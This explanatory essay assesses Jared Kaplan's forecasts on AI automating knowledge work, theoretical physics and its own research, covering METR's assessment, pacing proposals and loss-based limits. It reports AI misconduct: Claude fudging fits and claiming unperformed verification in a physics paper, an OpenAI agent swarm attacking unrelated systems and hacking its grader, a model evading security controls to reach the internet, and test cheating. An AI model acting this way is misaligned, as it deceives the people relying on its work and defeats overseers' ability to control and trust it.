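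Anthropic's own forecast is easy to confuse with Kaplan's. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave this about a 6% chance in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025). The company's deadline is only months away and comes before any of Kaplan's dates for human-level AI, so his forecasts will still be open if Anthropic's fails.

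### The missing economic effect

In his slides, Kaplan raised what he considered probably the most compelling objection to his own timeline. If AI was about five years from being able to automate knowledge work, he asked, "shouldn't the AI share of the economy already be much larger?"

The effect on jobs was still hard to find in early 2026. Anthropic's researchers calculated that their method would clearly detect a rise in unemployment from 3% to 6% in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Fortune (2026) reported in March that no such rise had happened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but by July 2026 his framing had "shifted considerably", according to Fortune (2026). Kaplan's claim is narrower than Amodei's, because AI can be capable of doing a job long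 before employers use it to do so.

In his Y Combinator talk, Kaplan answered his own objection by saying that AI was developing so quickly that people had not had time to build it into companies and science. He compared it to electricity, which helped factories most once owners redesigned them, and less when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the economy a poor test of his timeline, since slow adoption and weak AI would look much the same in employment figures for several years. Direct tests of AI's ability to do work, such as those by Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index, are better evidence.

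He had other doubts. On one slide at CERN, he asked whether he was simply crazy and answered "Definitely possible!" He has said that progress "could all plateau". The 2026 results show no sign of a plateau, but his dates require rapid progress to continue for at least another year or two.

### Theoretical physics

Physics is the field Kaplan knows best, and he thinks it suits AI because physicists can make progress "just by thinking". In 2025 he imagined AI systems doing 50 years' worth of theoretical physics in days or weeks. He told Wolchover that AI would reach the standard of physicists such as Nima Arkani-Hamed, whom he had worked with as a graduate student, and Edward Witten.

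In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could solve himself. He described the result on Anthropic's website. The problem concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz first asked all the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they "failed pitifully". He then had Claude work through a plan of 102 small tasks, giving it only written instructions.

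Claude produced a professional-looking draft in three days, but much of it was wrong. Claude had adjusted parameters to make the graphs agree. In one graph, it left out a source of uncertainty as too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. The central formula was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to confirm where the problem was, but Claude could fix it once he explained it.

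The finished paper took two weeks instead of the usual year, and contains a new theorem and predictions that experiments can test. Schwartz concluded that AI could do frontier physics under an expert's direction, but could not yet do science from start to finish. AI greatly sped up the work, but fell far short of the autonomy Kaplan had forecast. Claude also made the kind of error Kaplan had singled out in 2024, often saying it had verified results that it had not checked.

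OpenAI's models went further in 2026. Early in the year, GPT-5.2 helped find a formula for a certain kind of interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI explained that standard textbook arguments suggest this interaction has zero probability in the simplest calculations, but the formula covers special conditions in which it does not. Later, Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, wrote a paper on a long-standing difficulty in simulating certain particles on a grid. He called GPT-6 Astra "essential" to it, according to *AI and Chiral Fermions*, a post by Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University. Craig proposed the strategy and revised it with the model and outside experts. The model then led the final proof.

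The largest result came in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory. Theories of this type describe every fundamental force except gravity. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains that physicists have used these theories successfully for decades through approximations and simulations, but no one had proved that the exact theory makes mathematical sense. The proof is only the first step in solving another of the Millennium Prize Problems.

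OpenAI gave the material to a committee led by the Nobel Prize-winning physicist David Gross. The committee's November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reported that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang-Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The committee noted that a computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but people still had to decide whether this one proved what OpenAI had announced.

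Woit called the announcement a publicity stunt. OpenAI had also said that its work included a unified completion of the Standard Model, the set of equations for the known particles and the forces other than gravity. On the social network Mastodon, the user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted an objection that the construction has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacks a Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in that model. The objection concerns OpenAI's description of the physics and does not affect the Yang-Mills proof.

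Another overstated claim that month came from a Stanford physicist, whose paper credited GPT-6 Astra and claimed to turn gravity into a quantum theory. OpenAI's leaders shared it online. The physicist Oppenheim (2026) replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the paper did not come close, because it sidestepped, assumed away or ignored the problems that had stalled the same approach in the 1980s. He still thought AI would probably succeed eventually.

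These results show that AI has improved considerably since Kaplan made his forecast in January 2026. It is now strongest on problems whose answers a computer can check. It still relies heavily on physicists to choose worthwhile questions and to see what the answers mean for the real world. For Kaplan's forecast to come true, AI must do both mostly alone by January 2029 at the latest.

Some physicists doubted the forecast from the start. Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, told Wolchover that chatbots make mistakes and that students rely on them too much. "AI is making people worse at physics," she said. She may be right about students, but we can't infer from that how good the models will be in 2028.

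A more serious objection is that Kaplan could be right about the technology but wrong about its effect on jobs. 4 gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* argues that even if AI could write papers as good as Witten's, universities would not necessarily replace their physicists. Universities consider more than how much research their money buys. They have separate budgets for staff and equipment, and they want to hire people who can win grants, which an AI cannot apply for. Physicists might choose to hand most of their work to AI, but some subfields would do so quickly while others banned it.

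## Kaplan's forecast of a decision on self-improving AI

In the December 2025 Guardian interview that contained his white-collar forecast, Kaplan also predicted that between 2027 and 2030 people will have to decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He imagined people building an AI about as capable as themselves. That AI builds a better one, which helps build the next, until people no longer take part in the process, known as recursive self-improvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

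Kaplan called allowing AI to improve itself the "ultimate risk" and named two dangers. People could lose control of the systems and no longer know what the systems were doing or whether their goals were benign. Or someone could keep control of the systems and use them to seize power.

Kaplan forecast a decision on whether to let AI improve itself. He could be right about that and wrong about the intelligence explosion that might follow, because people might refuse, or they might agree and find that progress hardly speeds up. Landymore, in *Risky Business*, an article for the website Futurism, moves straight from the decision to the "ensuing" explosion.

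The choice Kaplan predicts arises when a developer has a system that could run AI research without people, or is close enough that the main thing missing is permission. His timing is right if this happens between 2027 and 2030. The choice never arises if AI cannot learn to do such research alone, or if companies hand over the work a piece at a time without anyone making a decision. In the second case, his forecast would be wrong even though the danger behind it had arrived.

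### Writing code, speeding up research and running it

Recursive self-improvement, as Kaplan described it, means AI running research itself. AI can write code without speeding up research much, or speed up research a great deal without being able to run it, but people often cite evidence for one of these abilities as if it proved another.

AI has gone furthest in writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is measured in lines of code, regardless of quality.

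Kaplan told the Guardian in 2025 that AI had in some cases doubled programmers' speed. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Neither number measures how much faster the models improve. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 15% to 20%. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is just part of the labour and researchers also need computing power for experiments. Some progress also comes from bigger training runs and more data, which faster engineers do little to provide.

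AI is also very good at experiments when someone else has set the goal. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

In a harder test, Anthropic had two researchers and a group of Claude agents work on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they could recover of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and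 the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Choosing what to work on is still mainly a human job. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. This suggests that Claude's judgment is improving, but it isn't evidence that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments where the human had done badly.

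Anthropic argues that progress could speed up a lot even if models never learn to choose good problems. Its reasoning is that most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and one person could direct far more of that work than before. This is plausible, but people would still be in charge of the research.

### How much faster has research become?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) gives the main estimates, which compare recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

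| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed at which Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks | About 2 times the earlier rate, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times |
| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
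| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it was less sure about late 2025, when other factors probably played a larger part. That fits nostalgebraist's suggestion of a single boost from large-scale RL, which would not be self-reinforcing.

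Readers cannot check the 80% figure. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR received free use of Claude but no payment, although Salvaggio calls the report commissioned. METR's independence is limited more seriously by its need for continued access to companies, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect that access.

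The assessment did expose a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of its August report, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

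According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. Researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company credited one new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

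A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. He meant that AI helps build its successors, a much weaker claim than that it builds them alone. Such help might also let a company release models sooner without a visible change in its index. Still, the October report is based on measurements, which are stronger evidence than an interview.

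### The first limits

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that in June 2026 Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors. By September its chief executive thought the slowdown was already due. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation, and that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen". In June his company had defined the term more strictly, as a system designing its successor with full autonomy, and had written that "we are not there yet". Kaplan also uses the stricter definition, and by that definition recursive self-improvement still had not begun in December.

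Amodei's other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that even one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk.

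He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access employees have, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators that access.

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining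 to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

The closest measure to the decision Kaplan forecast is a short waiting period at Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (Radar Digital, 2026). A two-week wait will not slow the company much, but it is a rule about when AI may help improve AI, and Anthropic adopted it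 before the period in which Kaplan expected the decision. The full decision has not come early, because no known system can yet do the research alone.

### Kaplan's answer to a limit on loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a different limit when he published his company's loss curve in November. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they met a set milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits because it also falls when a company trains more efficiently.

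In his post of December 4, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures. "We must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight," he wrote, because it is uncertain whether developers can align AI. This is firmer than his 2025 forecast that people would face a decision on self-improving AI, because it rules out one option. But he objected to using loss as the only limit. His first objection was that loss does not fully measure capability, so a limit on loss would miss everything a model learns from RL.

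A company could also manipulate the number by changing how it trains the model or the format of the test, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of the post. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

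Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit could make AI more dangerous. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into RL, which has its own alignment problems. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did when programmers used it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites the same post's point that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

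Larsen and colleagues, who study AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, share most of these worries. They think existing pretrained models might already be good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Unused discoveries would also accumulate, and a company could break the agreement to use them or a rival could steal them. They would still adopt the limit, because it would slow progress for a while and companies could amend it later, but they would prefer one that also restricted research into better algorithms.

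Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on loss would help. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights and equally good pretraining, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that this result would transfer so neatly, especially once RL was the only way left to compete.

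Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others. This partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint in November that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete measure.

Outside evaluators would have to check the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. In it, Anthropic also promises to bring in evaluators from several organisations. Yet during METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety. *How should we define "capabilities activities"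 for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, which would require this kind of check by someone outside the company.

### Who believes the forecast, and who should decide

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, estimates a 60% chance that AI will build its successor without people by the end of 2028, which is within Kaplan's window. Clark has the same financial interest in Anthropic's success as Kaplan, and the company's critics have long been suspicious of its warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fearmongering to win regulations that suited it. A year later the government's position had moved closer to Anthropic's. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with AI companies, recommends steps similar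 to his proposal for outside evaluators.

Other critics accept that the danger may be real but do not trust the companies to manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that the man calling for a slowdown runs the leading company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate", and objects that the company's race to lead the field pushes others to race too. So far, a few executives have decided when to train, how long to wait and what to disclose, although Kaplan spoke of a decision for humanity.

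In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. Anthropic's own evidence shows a similar gap, since Claude excels at experiments with a fixed goal but is weaker at choosing the goal. If the gap lasts, research will still need people in charge, and Kaplan's choice could come well after 2030.
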